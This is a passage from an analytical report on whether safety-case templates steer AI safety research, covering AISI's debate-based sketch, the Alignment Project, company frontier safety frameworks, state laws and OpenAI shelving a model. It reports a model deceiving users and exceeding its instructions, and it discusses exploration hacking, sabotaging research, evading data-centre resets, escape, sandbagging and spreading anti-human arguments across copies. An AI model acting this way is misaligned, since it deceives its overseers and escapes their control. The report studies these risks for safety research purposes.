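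A change to a company's list would best show whether templates affect research if the change had nothing to do with the state of research, for example if a new law required it. OpenAI requires tracked risks to be measurable, so it could drop a threat because it is hard to measure, which is the same reason researchers avoid it. Google DeepMind studied manipulation before adding it to its framework, so that addition may have followed from the research.

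Comparing companies with other funders is most informative if the two groups differ. If funders copy the companies, as they are assumed to in the chain from templates to research, both groups will neglect the same routes, but they would also do so if those routes were simply hard. Funders might instead look for routes that companies leave out and fund those. An omitted route would then have a small share of company research and a larger share elsewhere, and the total research on it might not fall.

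A shortage of evaluations is also ambiguous, because a threat that nobody understands is hard to test for. There would be stronger evidence that omission has an effect if outside researchers had already solved the difficulty by building a working test, and companies did not run it because no claim in their safety cases needed it.

### Other influences on the list and the research

A threat's severity can affect both whether a template includes it and how many people study it. If experts think a threat is unlikely to cause much harm, they have good reason to leave it out and to work on something else. A fair comparison therefore needs included and omitted threats of similar severity, and AI safety has no agreed way to measure severity.

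Medicine has several measures of severity, and they still lead to different results. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* compares the burden of diseases other than HIV with what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spend on them. The years of healthy life lost to a disease explained on average only 13% of the variation in funding. Sampat and colleagues (2013), by contrast, found a strong relationship between NIH funding and the deaths and hospitalisations associated with a disease. A study that adjusts for severity could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the measure it uses.

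Wentworth's critics stress that tractability affects which threats get studied. Commercial interest also affects this. Companies have business reasons to stop their AI agents from deleting customers' files, so they would pay for research on that problem even if no template mentioned it. They have less to gain from research on harms that build up across the whole economy.

News events can change both a list and research on the items in it. The US government maintains a list of tropical diseases for which drug companies can earn a reward, and it added Ebola and Zika between 2014 and 2016, when both were causing major outbreaks. Research on both diseases would probably have increased after those outbreaks even without the list.

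### What happened when diseases joined an official list

That list is the closest thing to a measured case. Congress set up the voucher scheme in 2007. A company that wins approval for a treatment for a listed disease receives a voucher that shortens the government's review of another product from the usual ten months to six. The company can also sell the voucher, and known prices have ranged from $67.5 million to more than $300 million.

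Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development*, counted clinical trials that started between 2005 and 2019. They had 13,803 trials, of which 1,733 were for listed diseases. Their method removes other influences by subtraction:

1. They took the change in trials for listed diseases in the US registry, where companies must register a trial to qualify for a voucher.
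2. They subtracted the change for heart disease, diabetes, lung cancer and stroke, which have large markets in rich countries and could not join the list.
3. They made the same comparison in registries outside the US and subtracted that result too.

The last step removes the effect of any outbreak that increased trials equally in every registry. The remaining effect was 0.41, with a standard error of 0.40 and a p-value of 0.31. Aerts and colleagues conclude that the voucher had no impact, but this is a stronger conclusion than the estimate supports. An estimate about as large as its standard error is compatible with both no effect and a noticeable one.

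The study has other weaknesses. Most of the diseases joined the list in 2007, so the data cover only two years beforehand. Three of the p-values for delayed effects are above 1, which is impossible, although the estimates are all smaller than their standard errors, so correct p-values would not make them significant. The method subtracts any increase in the other registries, so it would miss part of the effect if the list made a disease more prominent everywhere.

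In *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*, Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018) got a more positive result from a database that also includes work before clinical trials. For diseases with more than 10 million cases a year, the average number of new drug programmes rose from 21 a year in 2000–2006 to 53 a year in 2007–2016. For rarer diseases it rose from 2 to 12. A regression also suggested a positive effect, but Kerr and colleagues did not attribute the whole increase to the vouchers, because they were not fully confident in the regression and development for other infectious diseases had also risen. Similarly, a threat in AI safety could gain researchers after being added to a list simply because the field is growing.

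Companies can also collect a reward without doing much new research. *Priority without progress* (2026) examines all 14 vouchers awarded for these diseases from 2007 to 2024. The median product received US approval 8.7 years after its first approval or use in a country where the disease is common. An AI company could similarly support a newly listed claim by citing work it already had.

The comparison with AI has limits. Bringing a new drug to market costs around $2.6 billion, so even an expensive voucher covers only a small part of the cost. An AI evaluation is far cheaper, so modest credit might be enough to get someone to build one. The drug studies also measure the effect of adding a reward for a topic, which is weaker evidence about the effect of leaving a topic off a list.

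Unlike the two voucher studies, *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), by Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat, measured research funding. It covered 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008 and examined "soft earmarks", passages in congressional reports that urge the NIH to study a particular disease. According to NYU Stern's summary, lobbying and earmarks accounted for roughly 3 to 15% of the NIH's new spending on rare diseases.

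The NIH appeared to respond through calls for proposals on particular topics, not through grants for researchers' own ideas. Sampat and colleagues likewise found some evidence that funding for clinical trials responds more to the burden of disease than other funding does. If AI safety works the same way, a template would affect commissioned evaluations more than basic research. But Hegde and Sampat report only associations, and lobbying was more likely to be associated with a change in funding where the scientific opportunities were better, so tractability could explain part of the result.

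Official advice may also change very little. Ten years after an Institute of Medicine report recommended new criteria for setting NIH priorities, *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* found that funding matched the burden of disease in the US no better than before. Most previously underfunded conditions were still underfunded.

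## The view that writing safety cases draws research to the gaps

Gaps in a template can also attract research. AISI's alignment team argued this in May 2025, in an agenda for research on AI systems that might pursue very harmful plans outside human control. The team starts from a complaint much like Wentworth's, that researchers tend to pick problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test and neglect other areas that the whole effort needs. The team's explanation is that making such systems safe takes theory, experiments and engineering, and researchers can't easily see how the value of one project depends on what everyone else is doing.

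AISI's team uses safety cases to show where research is needed. It takes a proposal for training a safe AI system and writes the safety case that a developer could make if the proposal worked, leaving a gap wherever evidence is missing. It then tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, and to fund experts from that field who don't yet work on AI safety. Most of the problems are independent, so many people can work on them at once. Speaking as a member of the team in his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau said the team wanted to fund as many attempts as possible because many of the approaches were "somewhat neglected".

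### The debate-based sketch, claim by claim

The team's main example is the debate-based sketch. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company whose AI agent does AI research somewhat better than people do. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and hands over something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. People would struggle to check the paper, so the company trains the agent through debate. In the version they had in mind, one AI system (the prover) breaks a conclusion into smaller claims, and another (the estimator) gives each claim a probability. A model that imitates human judges decides which system did better. The aim is a game in which honest (meaning correct) answers win.

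The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the company is using the system.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

To show that the system plays well, a developer can point out that its scores have stopped rising. But scores might also level off because the system avoids some strategies so that training won't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide from people. Buhl and colleagues need a guarantee that the system is not passing up large rewards in this way. They do not know how to get one, and they call this a major gap. They also admit that it is mostly a hunch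 that exploration hacking is the main danger at this step, and they leave the box for evidence blank.

AISI proposed several experiments to address this gap. Researchers could train a model to hold back on purpose and then look for ways to stop it. They could also freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back.

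The link between good play and correct answers is harder to establish, because the company uses debate precisely where people cannot check the answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge look at each one. Nobody could afford to run it, but debate is supposed to reach the same answers cheaply. They see several ways for this to fail:

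- **Obfuscated arguments.** A dishonest debater can make an argument with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hope a new form of debate will prevent this.
- **Instability.** The new form works only if small changes in the estimator's probabilities leave the final answer unchanged. They have no evidence for this yet, and leave another box blank.
- **Shared human error.** Random mistakes by judges average out over training, but a bias that most people share does not.

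Much of the theoretical work that AISI wants stems from these gaps. It asks for forms of debate that need less computing power or less stability, and for a way to detect when an answer depends on questions that people may be getting wrong. It also wants a collection of debate questions on which obfuscated arguments would succeed, to find out whether the problem arises in practice.

To keep the error rate low during use, the developer keeps holding debates about the agent's work and retraining the agent on the results. This is enough only in what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, where the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one wrong answer could be disastrous, retraining comes too late. The developer would then need evidence that the agent's good behaviour was not limited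 to training, and Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas for getting it. They expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings.

To assess the claim that a few wrong answers can't do much harm, Buhl and colleagues assume that every wrong answer does as much damage as it could, and ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, which makes about 10 bad actions. If sabotage takes 50, the agent would need to coordinate across five runs. Resetting the data centre is meant to keep the runs apart. Buhl and colleagues worry that the agent might interfere with the reset, or might coordinate across runs without communicating because the same underlying system is used in each.

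This leads AISI to a further problem, which it calls "unexploitable search". A research question usually has many acceptable answers, and a model could always choose the ones that serve a hidden aim without any single answer looking wrong. AISI asks theorists for a method that makes the choice random in a way the model cannot exploit.

### How much the sketch added

AISI writes that the problems "are not novel to the safety case sketch". Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* in 2020. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind was already leading work on the new form of debate by the time of Pfau's talk, when the safety case was still a draft. Irving and two colleagues had also published one of AISI's main example problems, "eliciting bad contexts", in January 2025. This is the problem of finding the situations in which a seemingly well-behaved model would behave badly.

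Buhl and colleagues could describe the gaps so specifically because researchers had spent seven years on debate and had learned where it fails. This supports much of the view that templates follow research. Writing a safety case therefore seems to attract research best when the subject already has some.

AISI makes the more modest claim that the sketch makes clear exactly what researchers have to solve and what they may assume. If the task is to find the situations in which a model behaves badly, researchers who study the inside of neural networks can contribute without decoding a whole network. Theorists working on debate can assume that someone else will solve that part. This may help recruitment a good deal, since a mathematician can work on a precise question without first forming a view on the whole of AI safety.

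There is also some evidence that writing the sketch changed people's priorities. A member of the team wrote, in reply to a comment on the agenda, that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the problem than before. Buhl and colleagues report that writing the sketch gave them research ideas, and that the sketch became the basis of the alignment section of AISI's research agenda. Although these reports come from people who had already chosen the method, they are specific.

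A few of the problems do seem to be new. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* is a later list of problems it wanted to fund. Its section on supervising highly capable systems contains three established problems and two on which AISI knew of no earlier work. One is a test of how well reward models, which score other models' answers during training, can judge research advice. The other is a set of realistic alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse.

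### Holes inside the sketch and routes outside it

The blank boxes show what a developer still needs to defend the top claim. A threat unrelated to that claim cannot appear among them, so the threats they reveal depend heavily on which claim the author puts at the top.

AISI chose honesty for several reasons. A deceptive system could hide information that matters for safety, and many routes to serious harm involve deception. People could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, or use it for further safety research without fear of sabotage. AISI also thought honesty was more tractable than other aspects of alignment, because it is fairly easy to define, sometimes possible to verify, and already the goal of several research programmes.

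Those are sensible reasons, but the last is the same attraction to tractable problems that AISI's team wanted to correct. The map can correct it when researchers are choosing between gaps, but not when the team is choosing what to map.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge some of what they leave out. Their agent answers no questions that involve value judgements. They name three ways it could do harm (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre) but work through only the first. They include a side-claim that these three are the only relevant ones, and suggest supporting it with a threat analysis that includes input from experts. A second copy of the system advises staff, and they leave its dangers, such as persuasion and blackmail, to a separate argument.

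Other routes to harm don't involve dishonesty. An AI system could answer every question correctly while people came to rely on it so heavily that they could no longer judge its decisions. Truthful agents from several companies could still do damage through their interactions. Neither risk would appear as a blank box, because a developer could prove that the system is honest without mentioning it. AISI says only that honesty addresses "a reasonable portion of potential risks", and it plans further sketches on other subjects.

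If sketches do draw researchers to their gaps, this also somewhat supports the view that omission reduces research, because both views assume that people respond to the claims in a safety case. Routes outside the sketch lose researchers if people leave other safety problems to work on debate, but they lose only part of their share of the field if the people are new to it, as when the invented field of 18 researchers grew to 33. AISI's plan to recruit outsiders is therefore important to the argument.

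Authors can also look for threats before they choose a claim. In AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute's plan for all its teams, the group that studies autonomous systems says it first maps the risks with methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including the one Mylius used. The group then uses safety case sketches to look for gaps in the measures that keep AI systems under control. This does not guarantee a complete list of threats, but the list depends less on which claim looked tractable.

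### Clymer on rare failures

Joshua Clymer, lead author of the 2024 framework, gives the best example of a safety case leading someone to a problem outside the usual list. He expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they help researchers think more clearly, and he describes a danger he noticed this way. A fault in an AI system may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. For example, some future model might, with low probability, turn against people and then give all its other copies the argument that convinced it.

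Testing would probably miss this fault. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it appears in 1 conversation in 10 million. A developer who tests 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then has 100 million conversations with the model, the fault should appear about 10 times, and a single appearance might be enough if the copies can persuade one another.

Clymer thinks this is very hard to rule out by studying the model's behaviour, or even its inner workings. He suggests that developers may have to use a varied population of models, so that the same argument would not persuade them all. He says few people are thinking about this problem, and that he is doing so only because he was considering what a comprehensive safety case requires.

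The word "comprehensive" matters because Clymer was asking what it would take to show that nothing goes badly wrong, and that question leads to threats nobody has listed. An author who sets out to show that one agent is honest, or that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, has less reason to ask it. Clymer's account is also one person's recollection, and noticing a problem does not ensure that anyone studies it. Even after the 2024 framework described such spreading, no later template focused on it. Clymer thinks ordinary alignment or control research at an AI company would be more useful than helping a company write safety cases.

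### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 AISI backed its argument with funding by launching the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. This was a large sum for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the largest philanthropic funder of such research, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

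AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides the work into 11 areas. How many trace to the debate-based sketch depends on how strict one is:

| Link to the sketch | Areas | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the sketch by name and takes most of its problems from gaps in debate | Computational complexity theory | 1 |
| Covers a kind of work that the sketch calls for, along with other things | Learning theory; economic theory and game theory; reinforcement learning; cognitive science; interpretability; benchmark design; post-training | 7 |
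| No clear link | Information theory and cryptography; probabilistic methods; AI control | 3 |

On a strict count, 1 of the 11 areas qualifies, AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Even there, about 20 of the 34 example problems concern gaps in debate. The others come from elsewhere, including work on hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour and on informal arguments that a machine could check.

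The loose count of 8 out of 11 is too high. Interpretability would be on almost any list of alignment research, even without a safety case. The area on benchmark design covers both supervising capable systems, which fits the sketch, and AI control, which does not. But AISI's control team also writes sketches to find gaps, so the count would rise again if it included every sketch, not just the one on debate.

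AISI says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". Many of the alignment questions are about debate and similar methods. AISI says some areas have more detail mainly because its teams and their collaborators had already worked on them, and that readers should not take this as a sign of importance. So the fund's list partly followed earlier research, much as the templates did.

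The fund's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the winners, which AISI had chosen from a shortlist of 101. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The total averages about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

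AISI described three of the 60 projects to show their range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results.

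None of the three projects is about debate, although LawZero's has a similar structure. The economists do seem to be the sort of people AISI hoped to attract. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) had told an online forum of mathematicians that a core theme of the fund was to bring in more theorists, including people new to AI safety.

The sketch probably deserves little of the credit for this, because £27 million would have attracted applicants to almost any list of problems. AISI also welcomed proposals on problems outside its list. A better test would compare applications on problems from the sketch with those on other problems, given the same money and publicity. The fund does show that a public body which organised its thinking around safety cases interested hundreds of institutions in alignment. The sketch may have influenced research mainly by persuading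 the funder.

A second round was due in the summer of 2026. AISI has since said in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Several of the people behind the approach have also left AISI. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that members of AISI's alignment team had joined researchers from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, to found a non-profit called Sequent. It is now called Resolution, and its founders include Irving and Pfau. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in funding, plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. That is several times the Alignment Project's funding.

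The founders kept the idea of filling gaps but no longer organise the work around a single safety case. Resolution plans several lines of research at once because it knows of none highly likely to succeed alone, and it hopes that partial success in one will fill a gap in another. It also believes that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. It attributes this to the pull of urgent work on nearer-term systems and does not mention safety cases.

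### What AISI studies without a sketch

The alignment team is only one part of AISI, whose wider agenda has six risk domains: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, autonomous systems, influence over people, and the resilience of society. AISI says it chose them based on the severity of the harm, the threat to national security, and whether a government body was well placed to help. It did not derive them from the debate-based sketch.

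Some of the routes missing from the sketch appear here. The work on resilience, new in 2025, includes research on widespread overreliance on AI and on instability caused by many AI agents interacting. The work on influence includes experiments on how AI systems persuade and deceive people. Leaving these subjects out of a safety case for one honest agent evidently did not stop the same institute from studying them.

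Research on threats left out of the templates may still get less money. AISI's *Grants* lists 20 projects on risks to society from the spread of AI, under a scheme that AISI first announced at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, a year before the debate-based sketch. It also describes a Challenge Fund, open to work on cyberattacks, misuse and failures in systems such as finance and healthcare, with grants of up to £200,000. The Alignment Project's largest grants were five times that. The difference could reflect the credit that alignment work earns in a safety case, but it could equally reflect how dangerous AISI thinks misaligned AI would be, or how much outside donors were willing to give for alignment work.

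## How much weight safety arguments carry inside AI companies

AISI can fund work on any threat, but the view that leaving a threat out of templates reduces research on it assumes that companies must defend their safety claims before they release a model.

By late 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had policies on severe risks, and several governments had passed laws requiring such policies. Few of these rules require a safety case.

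### What the policies and laws require

Anthropic used to promise something close to a safety case, an "affirmative case" that it would write once a model passed a set level of skill at AI research. Anthropic would identify the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels, according to the promise as quoted by Bowman and colleagues. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed that level, though it was finding this harder to rule out with each model. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, which ended the duty before Anthropic had announced any model that triggered it.

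Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires a risk report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic has to explain how it chose which threats to cover, and it has to cover at least these four: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and the automation of research in fields such as AI itself. It also has to estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, but it doesn't have to conclude that the risk is low. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety, but won't commit to doing so alone. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models, however, it promises to require such an argument of itself and to delay its models if necessary.

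Google still uses safety cases. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires one for a model that reaches a "critical capability level", and an internal body has to accept the remaining risk before public release. The same rule applies to high-risk internal uses of models that can greatly speed up AI research. The framework sets levels in four areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk, so a threat outside the list cannot trigger a safety case. Misalignment on its own has only a lower "tracked" level, for models with some stealth and situational awareness, which requires periodic risk assessments but no safety case.

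OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a shorter list of "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To join it, a capability has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
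- The harm was not already possible with the tools of 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

Gradual loss of human influence might meet the last criterion, since it could be impossible to reverse, but it would probably fail the one on measurement. However, OpenAI keeps a second list, of "research categories" that fall short of the criteria, such as sandbagging and the ability to act for long periods without human direction. It promises to develop threat models (accounts of how the harm could happen) and tests for these. If OpenAI keeps that promise, leaving one of these threats off the main list will lead to research on it rather than reduce it. OpenAI makes no such promise for threats that are on neither list.

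The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to assess risks from CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to look for others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets the code and California's law, covers the same four risks. OpenAI also keeps its own separate framework, which does not include manipulation or loss of control as tracked categories and may define catastrophic risk differently.

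California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, names risks by defining a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Harm that builds up over years would not count as a single incident.

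New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect in January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Both laws broadly follow California's approach, in which the law describes the catastrophes and the developer identifies how they could happen.

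The rules in force at the end of 2026 compare as follows:

| Rules | Who chooses the risks | Does the company have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with four as a minimum | It has to explain whether benefits justify the risk |
| Google's framework | Google, in four areas | Yes, with a safety case at critical levels |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI, in three tracked categories | Yes, once a model reaches a "High" level |
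| EU code of practice | The code names four, and companies look for others | Yes, by criteria the company sets |
| California's SB 53 | The law, through its definition of catastrophe | No, but it has to publish and follow a framework |

Companies therefore have to cover certain risks, but the documents they write rarely decide whether they may go ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, similarly writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that much of the most promising regulation amounts to requiring a policy of this general kind, and that governments haven't come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

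### What changed at Anthropic

A document can affect research even if it doesn't determine whether a model is released. According to Bowman and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 pilot report led the company to "substantially revise" its threat models. The work also "supported" training changes meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

This is good evidence that writing a safety argument exposes gaps. Anthropic changed its account of how harm could happen because it tried to write one down in full, which no rule yet required. The evidence on training is weaker, because "supported" leaves open whether Anthropic would have made the changes anyway. The reviewers may also have contributed as much to these effects as the writing did. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both saw evidence that wasn't in the report and pushed for revisions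 over several rounds.

Karnofsky describes a larger effect on misuse, where the failure of a safety argument changed what a company did. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from one of its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

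Karnofsky writes that researchers had already prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. He doubts that Anthropic would have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy. The filters needed help from people across the company, including engineers who ran them in products and staff who dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. A public goal gave them all a reason to cooperate. Anthropic then wrote a report to justify its ASL-3 protections, and staff who want to loosen a filter have often heard that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update.

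Karnofsky's account of security is even closer to the claim that omission reduces research. The policy focused on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and especially on limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. He worries that Anthropic therefore underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of threats.

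This is the best evidence so far that a list can divert work from what it leaves out. But Karnofsky gives no figures and is describing security measures, not research on misalignment. The list was in a company policy, not a safety-case template. He was also defending a new policy he had spent a year pushing for, which gave him a reason to emphasize the old one's faults.

The old policy's next level shows that naming a goal isn't enough to motivate work on it. People took that level to require protection against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that without pausing development, or nearly pausing it. The work lost its earlier urgency, and he felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But he concludes that a goal has to be ambitious and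 achievable to motivate people, so a template that requires evidence no one can produce may attract little research even on the threats it covers.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy's influence came mostly from everyone knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support, and little from the threat of a pause. Anthropic now puts such goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them, one of which was to launch several unusually ambitious research projects. If Karnofsky is right, the Roadmap may now influence research at Anthropic more than the list of threats in the company's risk reports does.

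Outsiders can check little of this. In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the Roadmap and the risk reports but notes that both rely largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive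 Than Predecessor'*).

The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a release at OpenAI, but that is different from relying on a safety case to approve one. A single bad result can be enough to reject a model, whereas approving one based on a safety case requires support for every claim, including the claim that the company has considered all the important threats. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed both tests, OpenAI would have learned that the model behaved well on them, but little about any threat they didn't cover.

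Neither deception nor exceeding instructions is a tracked category in OpenAI's framework, so a threat can matter to a release decision without being on the main list. But the framework does require safeguards against misalignment before a model with a High level of hacking ability is used at large scale inside the company, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had placed an earlier Astra model at the even higher "Critical" level on 1 September. There was also a test that a model could fail for the two behaviours, which many omitted threats lack.

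OpenAI decided on its own to scrap Astra 6.1. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives the company credit but objects to leaving such choices to a private firm. Nothing in the episode suggests that merely failing to prove the model safe would have forced OpenAI to shelve it. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the decision about Astra, proposes that companies should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and was still working on the framework. The proposal would partly address the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late, at release.

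Other pressures were already changing OpenAI's practice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework after a breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If research on monitoring grows after 2026, the breach and the new hacking abilities may explain the growth better than any safety-case template.

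### Greenblatt and Clymer on adoption

Greenblatt doubts that companies will ever rely on the most demanding kind of safety case. Such a case would have to show that a company developing AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work has a total risk of causing an existential catastrophe below about 0.25%. If a company builds such AI within four years, he thinks there is less than a 20% chance that it can make this case.

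One reason is that the company would have to keep its models safe from the most capable state hackers, and the other is scheming. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence will be good enough to lower the probability of scheming to around 3%. Even then, the company would need to reduce the risk another twelvefold, from 3% to 0.25%. He sees about a 40% chance that control measures can't deliver even a tenfold reduction at a cost the company could bear.

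He doesn't expect companies to wait until they can do better, because a company that paused for many years would lose its place at the frontier. He thinks they would probably continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year. Anthropic's rewrite fits this prediction, and Karnofsky also believes that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't contradict the prediction, since giving up one release sets a company back far less than pausing for several years.

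Greenblatt's argument is about a very high standard, and safety arguments that fall short of it could still influence research. He accepts that requiring companies to write safety arguments might lead them to invest more in safety, but he expects the effect to be fairly small, especially at less responsible companies. If he is right, the effect of leaving a threat out of a template should be easiest to find at the companies that take safety arguments most seriously.

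Clymer is more optimistic and thinks companies could produce comprehensive safety cases now, but that publishing them is "more work than it's worth". Safety cases in the nuclear industry can be hundreds of pages long and go through slow reviews. He prefers risk reports for the near future, partly because safety cases would restrict AI development more and so have less political support.

His objection doesn't rule out safety arguments that companies write but never publish. These could direct research inside a company while outsiders saw only the results, which would make any effect of leaving out a threat harder to detect. Clymer also thinks companies can already offer high assurance against the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons, but won't be able to do so for vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. That fits what happened at Anthropic, where a goal about misuse had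 the clearest effect on research.

### Which companies and years to examine

Anthropic is the best place to look for an effect on research. Its policy could have influenced research on misuse from September 2023, and Karnofsky reports that it did. For misalignment, the summer 2025 pilot is the earliest document with a reported effect, and regular risk reports began only in 2026. Google is worth examining from 2025, when it published its scheming safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's list of tracked risks could have had an effect since 2023, but the company was still only proposing safety cases in September 2026.

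The EU code offers a better test than most changes to company policy because regulators, not OpenAI, added manipulation and loss of control to the risks OpenAI must assess. Research has had little time to respond, since the code's duties began to apply in August 2025 and the EU gained the power to enforce them a year later. The New York and Illinois laws cannot explain any change that came before companies started preparing for them.

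This timing also limits the effect the 2024 templates could have had. Anthropic's duty to argue that misalignment risk was acceptable never took effect, and OpenAI had no duty to write a safety case. If the templates drew research away from other kinds of misalignment before mid-2025, they probably did so mainly through AISI, other funders and researchers' own choices.

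## Manipulation by AI: dropped by one company and added by another

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of severe risks. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. Because these changes went in opposite directions on much the same threat, they are close to a natural experiment on whether such lists affect research.

Each company's list determines which risks it has to address when it argues that a model is safe, so research on other threats earns little credit. Neither list is a safety-case template, so the comparison tests whether researchers favor work that earns credit, and only indirectly tests the effect of templates.

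### OpenAI's tests before and after the change

Before April 2025, OpenAI rated new models from Low to Critical on CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. According to its *GPT-4.5 system card*, OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or lower after it had added safeguards, so a High score for persuasion would have blocked a release. Both o3-mini, in January 2025, and GPT-4.5, in February, scored Medium for persuasion. The precautions listed in the *o3-mini system card* included training the model to refuse some political persuasion tasks and watching for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

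OpenAI measured how persuasive GPT-4.5 was with two games between AI models:

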